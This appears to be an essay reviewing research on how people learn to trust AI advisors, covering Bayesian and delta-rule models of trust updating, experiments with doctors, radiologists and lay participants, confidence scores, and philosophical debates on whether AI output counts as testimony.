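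Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led participants to give up a right answer and by 3.7 when they ignored it. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the advice was equally wrong in both cases. Participants may also have followed the aid when they trusted it more, which left more room for their trust to drop.

To show that people overreact to failures, researchers need to compare how much people change their estimates with how much they should under Bayes' rule, given what they expected at the time. The reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues offers some evidence of this kind. Participants were slightly less likely to change their estimate after a success than after an equally surprising failure. The researchers also fitted 13 models to each participant's series of estimates in each task. A model in which estimates never change fitted best most often (35.5% of cases),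 followed by a model with separate learning rates for good and bad news (26%). But ten estimates are too few to identify a model reliably. In data simulated from the model with separate learning rates, the same method identified that model only 40% of the time.

### When a system improves or gets worse

An AI system's accuracy can change when developers update it, and can fall when people start giving it different questions. The Beta-Bernoulli model responds slowly to such changes because it gives old results as much weight as new ones. The main alternative is the delta rule, in which people move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. With a fraction of 10%, an estimate of 80% rises to 82% after a success and falls to 72% after a failure. A failure again has four times the effect of a success, but the steps don't shrink as people see more results.

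Suppose someone has a record equivalent to 100 answers, 90 of them right, and the system's accuracy then drops to 50%. After 20 more answers, ten of them right, the Beta-Bernoulli estimate is still 83%. A person using the delta rule would estimate about 55% on average. But while accuracy was still 90%, chance would typically have put the delta-rule estimate off by about 7 points, compared with 3 for the Beta-Bernoulli estimate. Which method works better depends on how often accuracy changes.

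Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared these and other models using data from three earlier experiments, in which 240 students classified ships on a display with an automated aid. After each classification, the students learned whether the aid was right and estimated the probability that its next answer would be correct. In most groups, the aid's accuracy changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55% and back.

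Students' estimates followed the aid's accuracy but lagged behind it. Among students for whom one model clearly fitted best, that model was the Beta-Bernoulli for at most 9% in any group. It did poorly even in the group where accuracy stayed at 75%, though those students could not have known it would.

The best model overall was a version of the delta rule in which people keep two running estimates, one slow and one fast. They report the slow one unless the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that something has changed, and then they report the fast one. Students in one group had, on average, a slow fraction of 3%, a fast fraction of 35% and a threshold of 31 points. A person with these values who starts at 80% and sees one failure has a slow estimate of 78% and a fast one of 52%. The gap is below the threshold, so they report 78%. After a second failure, the estimates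 are 75% and 34%, so they switch and report 34%. A success then narrows the gap to below the threshold, and they report the slow estimate again, now 76%. Confidence can therefore fall sharply after two failures in a row and recover after one success, even though the slow estimate has hardly changed.

Not all students learned this way. Among those with a clear result, a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the group. The share was highest in a group where accuracy fell only from 90% to 70% before recovering. Unchanging estimates are therefore not unique to the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

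Trust ratings follow changes in accuracy much less closely than probability estimates do. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge which of two colours was more common in an image, with advice from an aid whose accuracy changed over 300 images. Trust declined as accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, but it also declined as accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Trust did increase when accuracy rose from 70% to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is difficult to restore once people have used an unreliable system. But participants did not learn which answers were right, so those who started with the poor aid may not have noticed that it was improving.

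Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the correct answer after each image. Even with this feedback, trust did not follow the aid's accuracy as it rose or fell. People who started with an accurate aid trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, including at the end, when their aid was no better than a coin toss and the other group's was always right.

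Neither learning model explains this. Both aids had been 75% accurate overall by the end, so the groups' trust should have converged if people weighted all results equally. If they gave more weight to recent results, they should have ended up trusting the improving aid more. People may form an attitude early and stop revising it. They may also have known that the aid's accuracy had changed but not shown it when rating only whether they could trust the aid. The students who classified ships answered a more precise question, and they did so after every result instead of every tenth one.

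People may even defer more to a better aid without realising that it is better. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 participants made a choice, saw the aid's recommendation and could then switch. They were not told the correct answer. Their trust stayed flat, but they switched more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse.

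Holland and colleagues interpret this as evidence that dependence on an aid can change independently of trust. The change in dependence doesn't require people to learn anything about the aid. When the aid is always right, people disagree with it only when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of those answers. When it is right half the time, it also contradicts many of their correct and confident answers. A person with a fixed opinion of the aid would therefore switch to its answer in a larger share of disagreements when it is always right.

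### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

People may also draw different conclusions from the same record depending on who or what produced it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) recruited 900 people and analysed 810, excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records of eight successes and failures and decided each time whether to count on the ninth result being a success. Participants were split into three groups that saw the same records. One group read that an AI had predicted whether share prices would rise or fall, another that a person had, and the third that the results came from rolling dice against a fixed but unknown threshold.

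Participants counted on the AI to succeed 56 percentage points more often after mostly successful records than after mostly unsuccessful ones. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 for dice. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", somewhere between a person and a mechanical process.

Participants clearly reacted differently to AI than to dice, but whether they also reacted differently to AI than to humans is doubtful. The difference between AI and humans was not significant in a simple comparison of participants' average reactions (p = 0.19), but it was highly significant in a regression on their individual choices. The regression probably overstates how certain the result is, because it accounted for differences in how often people counted on success but not in how strongly they reacted to the record.

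Participants probably reacted too weakly to the dice records. Because the threshold stayed the same within a record, past successes were evidence that it was low. If a roll must exceed the threshold and all six thresholds are equally likely, the chance of another success is about 70% after six successes in eight and 30% after two in eight. Participants had less reason to learn from the forecasters' records, since predicting a share price from five days of data is close to guessing. Yet a strong reaction to a record isn't necessarily a mistake, because even a slight change in belief could justify a different choice. Someone who thinks success is 51% likely should count on it, and so should someone who thinks it is 80% likely. The experiment measured how often people followed the record, so it may not show how much their expectations changed.

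Participants who thought the results came from dice counted on another success about 14 percentage points less often when the successes came late in a record instead of early, as if a failure were due. With AI and human forecasters, the order made almost no difference on average, as the Beta-Bernoulli model implies.

At the end, participants chose whether an AI or a person would supply one last record. About 82% of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, which suggests that they expected more of it than of a person, though the choice didn't measure expected accuracy. About 82% of those who had seen human forecasters also chose the AI, but only 57% of those who had seen the AI did.

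Exactly half of the results in the 24 records were successes, which may have been about what people expected of human forecasters but less than they expected of an AI. A wish for variety would not explain the pattern, because it would have led people who had seen only human forecasters to choose the AI more often than people who had seen neither, and they did not.

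## What changes when people are told the accuracy

A person would need about 120 checked answers, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that an AI is right 80% of the time rather than 70%. One sentence in the instructions could tell them the same thing. But to benefit, they have to notice the figure, believe it, work out what it means for the case in front of them, and act on it, and they can go wrong at each step.

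### Noticing and believing a stated figure

In Loconte, Monaro and colleagues' *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were lies with help from an AI whose accuracy they had been told. Afterwards, they had to pick that accuracy from six options. Of the 427 who had passed an earlier attention check, 52 chose wrongly. If everyone who didn't know guessed at random, about one in seven of the 427 had missed or forgotten the figure.

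People who notice an accuracy figure seem to believe it at first, even when it is false. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015) gave people two tasks to do at once and an automated aid that was 75% reliable. They told each group that the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, and each group initially expected the reliability it had been told.

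The low figure had a longer effect than the high one. After the first day, the estimates of people who had heard 90% no longer differed detectably from the truth. People who had heard 60% still underestimated the aid at the end of both the two-day and the four-day experiment. The Beta-Bernoulli model can't explain this difference, because both groups started 15 points from the truth and the model predicts that their errors would shrink at the same rate. Perhaps people remember an aid's failures better than its successes. That would lower everyone's estimates, correcting overestimates but preserving underestimates.

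The false figures made little difference to how much people used the aid, and Barg-Walkow and Rogers conclude that incorrect statements about reliability don't appear to affect use. But their participants were busy with a second task, so they had a reason to use the aid whatever they thought of it. Someone who can give a question their full attention might respond more to the figure.

Information about a system's limits can also change how people react to its errors. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that malfunctions in an automated vehicle temporarily lowered people's trust, but that giving them transparent information beforehand could prevent the drop. The information may have kept people from concluding after one failure that the system was broken.

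A stated accuracy figure tends to influence people less than experience with the system does. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites earlier research in which people relied more on a system described as accurate, but seeing it give right answers mattered more. We can think of a stated figure as a prior whose strength depends on how much people trust its source.

### The same accuracy from an AI and a dipstick

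Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested whether doctors respond to a stated accuracy the same way for an AI as for a familiar test. They had 372 Danish primary care doctors read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the doctors estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again.

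One group received a result from a dipstick, a quick urine test that the physicians knew well, and the other received one from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. Both groups read that their method detected 80% of infections (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out infection in 60% of patients without one (its specificity).

Dipstick results changed physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and AI results changed them by 10.9, or 41% less. Much of the gap came from physicians who ignored the AI. About 34% of those who saw AI results changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. If we treat these physicians' changes as zero, their larger share in the AI group accounts for about 70% of the gap.

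The physicians seem to have noticed the figures, because in a later part of the experiment, those who read higher figures changed their estimates more after positive results. They also didn't think the AI was less accurate than the dipstick they used at work. Before reading the AI's figures, they had estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50%, both slightly lower than the figures for the AI.

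Huang and colleagues asked physicians what they had considered. Those who ignored the AI were more likely to mention scepticism or the tool's lack of transparency. One comment was "I don't trust AI yet". Those who used the AI were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. None of the physicians mentioned legal liability.

Stating the accuracy can't remove this kind of distrust if people doubt the figure. Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that the AI's figures are right, and that otherwise the tool is useless and gives a positive result to 60% of patients whether or not they are infected. A positive result should then raise the doctor's estimate of the chance of infection from 50% to 58%. If the doctor fully believed the figures, the estimate should rise to 67%, about twice the increase. Such doubt can be reasonable, since the physicians knew the dipstick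 from years of practice but had only the researchers' word for the AI's accuracy.

Physicians also responded differently to positive and negative results. With these figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection (0.8/0.4), while a negative one divides them by three (0.2/0.6), so the negative result is stronger evidence. The table applies Huang and colleagues' estimated weights to a physician who starts at 50%.

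| Result | Bayes' rule | Physicians with the dipstick | Physicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians changed their estimates of infection as much after a positive AI result as after a negative one. General distrust of the AI doesn't explain this, because physicians responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but gave its negative results too little weight. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training teaches doctors to use a negative dipstick to rule out infection, while they had only two percentages to judge the AI by. Physicians were also 38% less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

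### Applying an average to one patient

A doctor who believes both percentages still has to combine them with the patient's risk of infection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. The AI will give positive results to 80 of them and to 360 of the 900 uninfected patients, so only 18% of its positive results will be correct. It will be correct for 62% of all patients, while a doctor who assumed that nobody was infected would be correct for 90%. If most patients were infected, the AI would be more accurate overall, and its positive results would be far more reliable.

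The doctor also has to consider whether the AI's result is based on information the doctor already has. The patient descriptions in the Danish experiment included age, other illnesses and current prescriptions, all of which could also be in the records the AI used. An AI result based partly on the same information should change the doctor's estimate less than a chemical test does, which could justify some of the 41% gap.

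However, physicians probably didn't reason this way, because they ignored the overlap between the AI result and other evidence even when Huang and colleagues pointed it out. In the last three cases, every physician saw a dipstick result and an AI result that agreed. One group read that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and saw a reminder of this in each case. The other group read that it had not. Under Bayes' rule, the first group's estimates should have changed by 7.3 points less on average. The average changes were almost the same in both groups, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 3 points.

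### Underweighting the AI and neglecting overlap

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured both mistakes in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. This is the study mentioned earlier that found weights of 0.26 on the AI and 0.87 on the doctors' own judgment. The radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities in chest X-rays, sometimes with the help of an AI's probabilities.

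The radiologists' training materials described the AI's accuracy, compared it with that of radiologists, and showed the AI's output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. It was more accurate than 78% of them, but having its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy.

To measure the weights, Agarwal and colleagues had some of the radiologists assess the same patients with and without the AI. One group did so in sessions at least two weeks apart, and another assessed every patient without the AI first. The combined opinion of five specialists served as the correct answer. The researchers used it to estimate the AI's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given AI prediction is if the patient has the abnormality than if they don't. They then fitted this equation:

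log(odds with the AI) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds without the AI)

Here *b* and *d* are the two weights, which should both be 1. Radiologists' stated probabilities are noisy, which could distort both estimates, so the researchers corrected for this using other radiologists' assessments of the same patients.

If people weight their own evidence correctly, giving the AI's advice too little weight can't by itself make the AI's help harmful. They move in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI changes their decision only when correct weighting would also have changed it.

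People who ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. X-rays show a shadow in 90 of them and in 90 healthy patients, so a radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at 50%. The AI detects both the shadow and finer details. It gives a 33% chance of disease to 81 of the patients with the shadow, 27 of whom have the disease, and to no one else.

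The AI's estimate of 33% is exactly right for these patients, so the radiologist should lower their own estimate from 50% to 33%. But only 10% of all patients have the disease, so a radiologist who treats the AI's opinion as independent of their own will take 33% as further evidence of disease. An AI estimate of 33% is 4.5 times as common among patients with the disease as among healthy ones, and multiplying the radiologist's odds by 4.5 raises their estimate to 82%. With a *b* of 0.26, the estimate still rises, but only to 60%.

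Radiologists made this mistake when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. On average they raised their own estimates, although the best use of the AI would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues compared three models of how radiologists used the AI, and the one in which radiologists ignored overlap fitted best. In the 21.5% of assessments where ignoring overlap was expected to move estimates the wrong way, seeing the AI's prediction increased radiologists' average error by 4.3 percentage points, whereas ideal use would have reduced it by 8.3.

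The researchers had not planned this modelling, and they measured errors against specialists' opinions because many of the abnormalities have no definitive test. Still, the two mistakes need different remedies. A higher stated accuracy might persuade radiologists to give the AI more weight, but if they continued to ignore overlap, the radiologist in the example would move from 60% towards 82%.

### Believing the figure but preferring one's own answer

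People can also accept that an AI is accurate and still think that they are better. Loconte and colleagues had 373 participants read accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, each with a rating from a simulated AI that was described as either 54% or 89% accurate. At the end, participants compared the AI's performance with their own on a scale from 1 (the AI was better) to 10 (they were better). The average was 6.5 among those told the AI was 54% accurate and 5.95 among those told it was 89% accurate, which is still slightly above the midpoint of 5.5.

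According to the deference rule, people who think this should keep many of their own answers, and doing so lowered these participants' accuracy. In randomly chosen pairs of one true and one false statement, participants with the better AI rated the true one as more truthful 76% of the time, while the AI did so 90% of the time. With the weaker AI, the figures were 57% for participants and 54% for the AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

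The AI and the participants both rated each statement from −50 (confident it was a lie) to +50 (confident it was true). Participants' ratings were about five points closer to the AI's when its stated accuracy was 89%. The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference was due to the stated accuracy, because the two AIs also gave different advice and every group was told an accuracy.

Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject the AI's judgments more when it is confident, especially when it accuses someone of lying. But a confident rating leaves more room to disagree. Suppose someone starts at 0, meaning they have no opinion, and moves halfway towards the AI's rating. They end up 2.5 points from a rating of −5 and 22.5 points from a rating of −45, even though the confident rating moved them nine times as far.

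The evidence on accusations is stronger because the scale is symmetrical. On average, participants rated statements 19.4 points more truthful than the AI did when it called them lies, but only 5.3 points less truthful when it called them true. In the weekend-plans experiment, people also accepted "true" verdicts far more often than "false" ones. Participants may have thought most of the statements were true, or they may have been reluctant to accuse anyone, which a higher stated accuracy would not change.

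*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also gives evidence of incomplete deference, in a task that involves no accusations. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles after reading that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right on 37.0% of the puzzles on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, only a third of the way from their own accuracy to the AI's stated accuracy.

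### One average or a figure for each answer

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of disclosure. They had 272 Americans predict whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year, from details such as education and working hours. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Everyone made 10 practice predictions and then 40 paid ones, and learned after each whether they had been right.

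| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy had little chance of helping them, because they were right 78% of the time without the AI and would have gained only two percentage points by always following it. To gain more, they had to work out which of its predictions to reject.

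The last two groups were significantly more accurate than people without the AI, but only 2.9 and 1.9 points more accurate than the group that saw only the overall figure. These two differences each have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither is clear evidence that the more detailed figures are better than the overall one.

Behzad and colleagues showed participants how often the AI had been right about similar people. To group similar people together, they trained a second program to predict when the AI would be wrong. A figure like this is easier to interpret than a confidence score because it is a record of past results, but its usefulness depends on how well people are grouped. The second program's predictions of when the AI would be wrong were right only 66% of the time.

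Behzad and colleagues also chose the AI's mistakes so that half of them came with misleadingly high extra figures. People who saw either kind of detailed figure were less likely than those who saw only the predictions to follow wrong predictions with low figures, and more likely to follow wrong predictions with high ones. The benefit therefore depends on how often a system gives high figures for wrong predictions, which will differ between systems.

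Whether confidence scores help also depends on which questions people find hard. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of the answers it marks as confident and 65% of the rest, with equal numbers of each. Someone who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of question should defer only on the confident answers, which makes them right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for always deferring. But if they are right on 90% of the questions the AI is confident about and 60% of the others, the AI is better on both, so they should always defer and the confidence scores don't help them.

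*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores led people to accept an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

Even when confidence scores are useful, people may not make full use of them. In a second study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people solved visual puzzles with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Those who saw the probability it gave to each possible answer were right 60.5% of the time, not detectably better than those who saw only its chosen answer. The researchers found that following the AI when its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise keeping the participant's answer, would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles. They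 worked out this rule afterwards, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

On questions from the American law school admission test, people were right 47.0% of the time with probabilities and 48.5% without them. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit in either task.

Other recent experiments suggest that confidence scores have limited effects. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, though this depended on the quality of its explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

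In principle, a confidence score for each answer can be far more informative than an AI's average accuracy. *Learning to Trust* (2026) simulated an AI that was right exactly half the time, so its overall accuracy was no help in deciding when to believe it. Yet an ideal observer could have used its confidence scores to tell its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time. In one version, the AI was more confident when it was wrong. Its scores were just as informative, but only to someone who had learned that higher confidence meant an answer was more likely to be wrong.

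### When a figure is worth stating

Telling people a system's accuracy should help most when the accuracy they expect is far from the true accuracy and their confidence in their own accuracy lies between them. This is more likely where systems vary widely in quality. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants could make each decision themselves or choose an AI from a pool that contained some poor systems. Full information about the AIs made people delegate more only when poor systems were common, and partial information had no detectable effect on delegation however common they were. When poor systems are rare, an AI chosen without information is usually good, so people lose little by not knowing which one they have.

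Telling people the AI's accuracy should make little difference when they already expect roughly the right figure, as they did on average in the photograph experiment, or when they and the AI are about equally accurate, as in the income task. People can also stick with their choice because they are sure of their own answer, in which case it may be more useful to tell them how often they are right themselves.

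A true accuracy figure can mislead people when it comes from easier questions than theirs. Suppose someone knows they answer 75% of their questions correctly and expects an AI to answer 65% correctly. They learn that it scored 90% on a published test, so they start deferring to it. If it answers only 60% of their questions correctly, their accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. The game-show AI's overall accuracy could have misled participants with the worst advisor in this way, because the AI was wrong on most of the transcripts they read.

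## What an uninformed person should expect

Most AI systems come without an accuracy figure, so people have to start with their own expectation, which can be reasonable and still be wrong. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, notes that someone may reasonably think a wise advisor foolish, because evidence can mislead. People expected the game-show AI to be 60% accurate, which was close to GPT-4's overall 56% but far too high for the worst advisor. Their expectation was equally reasonable in both cases, because they didn't know which advisor they had.

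A prior is accurate if it matches this particular advisor, and reasonable if it fits what the person knows. A reasonable prior should be right on average over many situations that look alike to that person, though it may be badly wrong in any one of them. Philosophers disagree about how to find such a prior when a person knows almost nothing.

### Spreading belief evenly

The oldest proposal is the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them all the same probability. In the game show, that person could treat the three contestants as equally likely to be the real one, which gives the AI's choice a one in three chance of being right. They could also treat every level of AI accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. Someone who is 40% sure of their own guess should keep it on the first calculation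 and defer to the AI on the second.

On a yes-or-no question, both calculations give 50%, so the conflict is easy to miss. The gap between them grows with the number of possible answers. With ten, one calculation gives 10% and the other still gives 50%.

Restricting the principle to accuracy levels doesn't remove the problem, because people can describe accuracy in more than one way. Suppose someone is sure only that an AI is right between 50% and 99% of the time. If they spread their belief evenly over that range, they expect an accuracy of 74.5%. But they have just as much reason to describe the AI by how many questions it answers, on average, for each mistake. The same range then runs from 2 questions to 100, and if they spread their belief evenly over those numbers, they expect an accuracy of about 96%.

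The two game-show calculations also differ in what they assume about the AI. The figure of one in three is right only if the AI's choice is unrelated to who is telling the truth. A person who is certain of that has assumed the AI is guessing, which is a strong opinion about something they know nothing about, and no run of right answers would change their mind. Spreading belief evenly over accuracy levels is more cautious. It has a prior strength of only 2, as if the person had already seen one right answer and one wrong one, so a single right answer raises the expected accuracy from 50% to 67%. It may be a poor starting point, but it does little harm if the person can soon check some answers.

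In practice, almost everyone knows more than this. They know that somebody built the AI and chose to offer it, and people seldom offer a tool that does no better than guessing unless they mean to deceive. This gives them a reason to look at how well other systems have done.

### The record of similar systems

Someone facing an unfamiliar AI can start from the accuracy of similar systems, just as a doctor who knows nothing about a new patient starts from how common a disease is among similar people. Statisticians call such a comparison group a reference class, and it can be hard to decide which systems belong in it. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that the same event can be classified in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. He argues that this problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including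 the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, although it is usually associated with the one that defines them as frequencies.

The game-show AI belongs to several classes. It is a language model, and ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux gave it. It is also a lie detector, and the one that von Schenk and colleagues built was right 67% of the time when guessing would have been right half the time. Finally, it is an AI that researchers show to paid participants. Researchers often fix the accuracy of such systems in advance, and in the experiments described above they set it anywhere from 20% to 95%. An experienced participant on Prolific could therefore reasonably expect an AI in a study to be less accurate than the chatbot they use at home.

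A narrow class is more relevant but contains fewer systems, so its average is less certain. A standard compromise is to take a weighted average of the narrow and broad classes. Suppose someone knows that three AI lie detectors were right 50% of the time on average, and that language models in general are right on 80% of questions. If the accuracy of lie detectors varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of three has a standard error of about 9 points. If average accuracy on a kind of task also typically differs from the general figure by 15 points, the narrow average should get three times the weight of the broad one, and the best estimate is 57.5%. This method assumes the classes have already been chosen, so the person must still decide whether "language models" was the right broad class and whether a lie detector for court testimony should have counted among the three.

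Records also go out of date. On the Wikipedia statements that Agarwal and colleagues used, GPT-4o was right 73% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5.6 Sol with web access is right 86% of the time. Someone who bases their prior on systems from two years ago will probably underestimate a new one's accuracy.

Even so, a reference class, unlike indifference, also indicates how firmly to hold the prior. If the systems in the class have an average accuracy of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, the matching prior has a strength of *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1 imagined answers. For an average of 60%, that is about 10 answers if the standard deviation is 15 points and 95 if it is 5 points.

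### Default trust in what people say

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about people for more than two centuries. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, imagines asking a stranger where she grew up and being told Spokane. The listener has no evidence for or against her trustworthiness. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought people may believe such a statement. Tyler Burge, a contemporary defender of this view, bases it on what he calls the Acceptance Principle: a person who understands what someone presents as true is entitled to accept it unless they have stronger reasons not to. Reductionists, who side with David Hume, reply that the listener should suspend belief until they have grounds for thinking the stranger sincere and competent. They think the right to believe testimony reduces to ordinary observation, memory and inference.

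The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main arguments. Reductionists worry that if people needed no evidence of reliability, they could be gullible and still be justified, for example in believing a random blogger. In Jennifer Lackey's example, someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, yet believing it seems irrational.

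C. A. J. Coady objects that reductionism leaves people with almost nothing to believe. To check whether testimony is generally reliable, a person would have to confirm a vast number of facts about subjects like history and medicine themselves, because asking someone else would mean relying on testimony again. Elizabeth Fricker's version of reductionism avoids this problem by requiring evidence only about the particular speaker, subject and occasion. Critics reply that even this is too much, since a traveller who has just arrived in a foreign country can surely believe a passer-by's directions to the hotel while knowing almost nothing about the passer-by.

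An unknown AI resembles the passer-by in that its text is fluent and there may be no particular reason to doubt it, but as with the notebook, the reader can't assume that whatever produced the text is like an honest local. Coady's objection is much weaker here because a person can check an AI against books, experts and their own experience, without relying on AI. They could demand evidence about AI and still have other sources to believe.

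### Whether default trust extends to AI

Reid trusted people because he thought God or nature had disposed them to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when a speaker is unreliable. Nobody has shown that language models are disposed to tell the truth, and people's sense of who is unreliable developed among human speakers, so it may not work on AI. Developers may train an AI to be accurate, but an uninformed person doesn't know whether they succeeded.

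Burge's more abstract argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, is that speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources can be relied on to present the truth. He later withdrew his claim that beliefs acquired this way could be independent of all sensory experience, but he kept the Acceptance Principle. It is disputed whether a chatbot's answer, though as intelligible as a person's, is a sign of thought, and a model can write false statements as fluently as true ones.

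The third step has a weakness even when applied to humans. Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but argues that Burge fails to ground it in the nature of reason. If people are instead reliable because of how human social life happens to work, an AI as rational as a person might still lack whatever keeps people honest.

Burge also ties the right to believe to reliability in normal conditions. Graham explains these as the conditions in which people acquired their ability to understand speech, which included other people but no chatbots. On Burge's account, listeners keep the right outside normal conditions if they have no reason to think they have left them, as when they unknowingly listen to a habitual liar. So someone who mistakes a chatbot's message for a human's would seem to keep the right to believe it, while someone who knows it came from a chatbot may have lost that right.

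*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) rejects the possible reply that language models inherit the reliability of the human writing they learned from. A model inherits what people have said without gaining the standing of a speaker, and its origin in human writing supports its answers only if the corrections people make to one another's claims survive its training. Whether they do again depends on the particular model.

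Many philosophers deny that AI gives testimony. *Can Conversational AIs Testify?* (Faria, 2024) describes an orthodox view on which a testifier must have beliefs, intend to testify and be responsible for what they say. On this view, a chatbot is at most an instrument, like a thermometer. Faria counts Coady among those who hold it, so Coady, a leading advocate of trusting people by default, would apparently not extend that trust to AI. According to *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024), Ernest Sosa requires that an instrument be reliable and that its user have some basis for assuming so, such as having seen it work or having heard from others that it does. Someone who knows nothing about an AI has no such basis.

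*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that we already treat AI answers as testimony, because we rely on them in forming beliefs and adjust our trust by subject and track record. But people also adjust their trust in bathroom scales by track record, so this practice is equally consistent with treating AI as an instrument. And even if AI can testify, it doesn't follow that people should trust it by default. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that what a speaker must be like is a separate question from what a hearer needs in order to be justified. A reductionist could accept that a chatbot makes assertions and still want evidence that they are usually true.

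Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. Whether or not their philosophy of language is right, accepting responsibility is some evidence that a tool is accurate, because a hospital that answers for a diagnostic tool's errors has a motive to test it. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, goes further and argues that people can't gain knowledge by trusting generative AI, because it is an unsafe source, roughly one whose claims could too easily have been false.

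That conclusion matters less to someone choosing between their own answer and an AI's. If the AI is right 80% of the time and they are right 60%, deferring is the better choice, whether or not it gives them knowledge. Neither side of the testimony debate offers such a percentage. Someone with a right to believe the AI "unless there are stronger reasons not to" still doesn't know what to do when they disagree with it, since their own judgment may be such a reason.

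Some philosophers hope that users can spot bad answers. Iizuka attributes this idea to Adam Carter and gives a simple model of it. The AI's answers are true with probability *a*, and the user correctly recognises an answer as true or false with probability *b*. An answer the user accepts is then true with probability *ab*/(*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, the result is 93%.

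Iizuka warns that nobody knows how well people can filter AI answers, and a *b* of 90% looks very optimistic. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people rated right answers above wrong ones only about 60% of the time. That corresponds to a *b* of about 60% in Iizuka's model. Filtering would then raise accuracy from 60% to 69%, but the user would reject nearly half of the answers. In *On Trusting Chatbots*, Magnus (2025) is also doubtful and argues that the strategies people use with familiar sources run into new difficulties with chatbots.

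### A range instead of a number

A reader might object to giving a single figure at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* illustrates the objection with a forecast of global temperatures. If 75% seems a sensible probability, why not 75.001%? Defenders of imprecise probability represent a person's belief as a set of probabilities, all compatible with the evidence. For the game-show AI, the set might run from 35%, slightly better than guessing, to 80%, the general record of language models.

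Using a set of probabilities instead of a single number describes ignorance more accurately, but it often leaves the choice open. A person who is 30% sure of their own answer should defer, and one who is 90% sure should keep it. For someone who is 50% sure, some probabilities in the set favour deferring and others don't. That person could decide by the worst case and keep their answer, or by the best case and defer. They could also use the middle of the range, but that means relying on a single number again.

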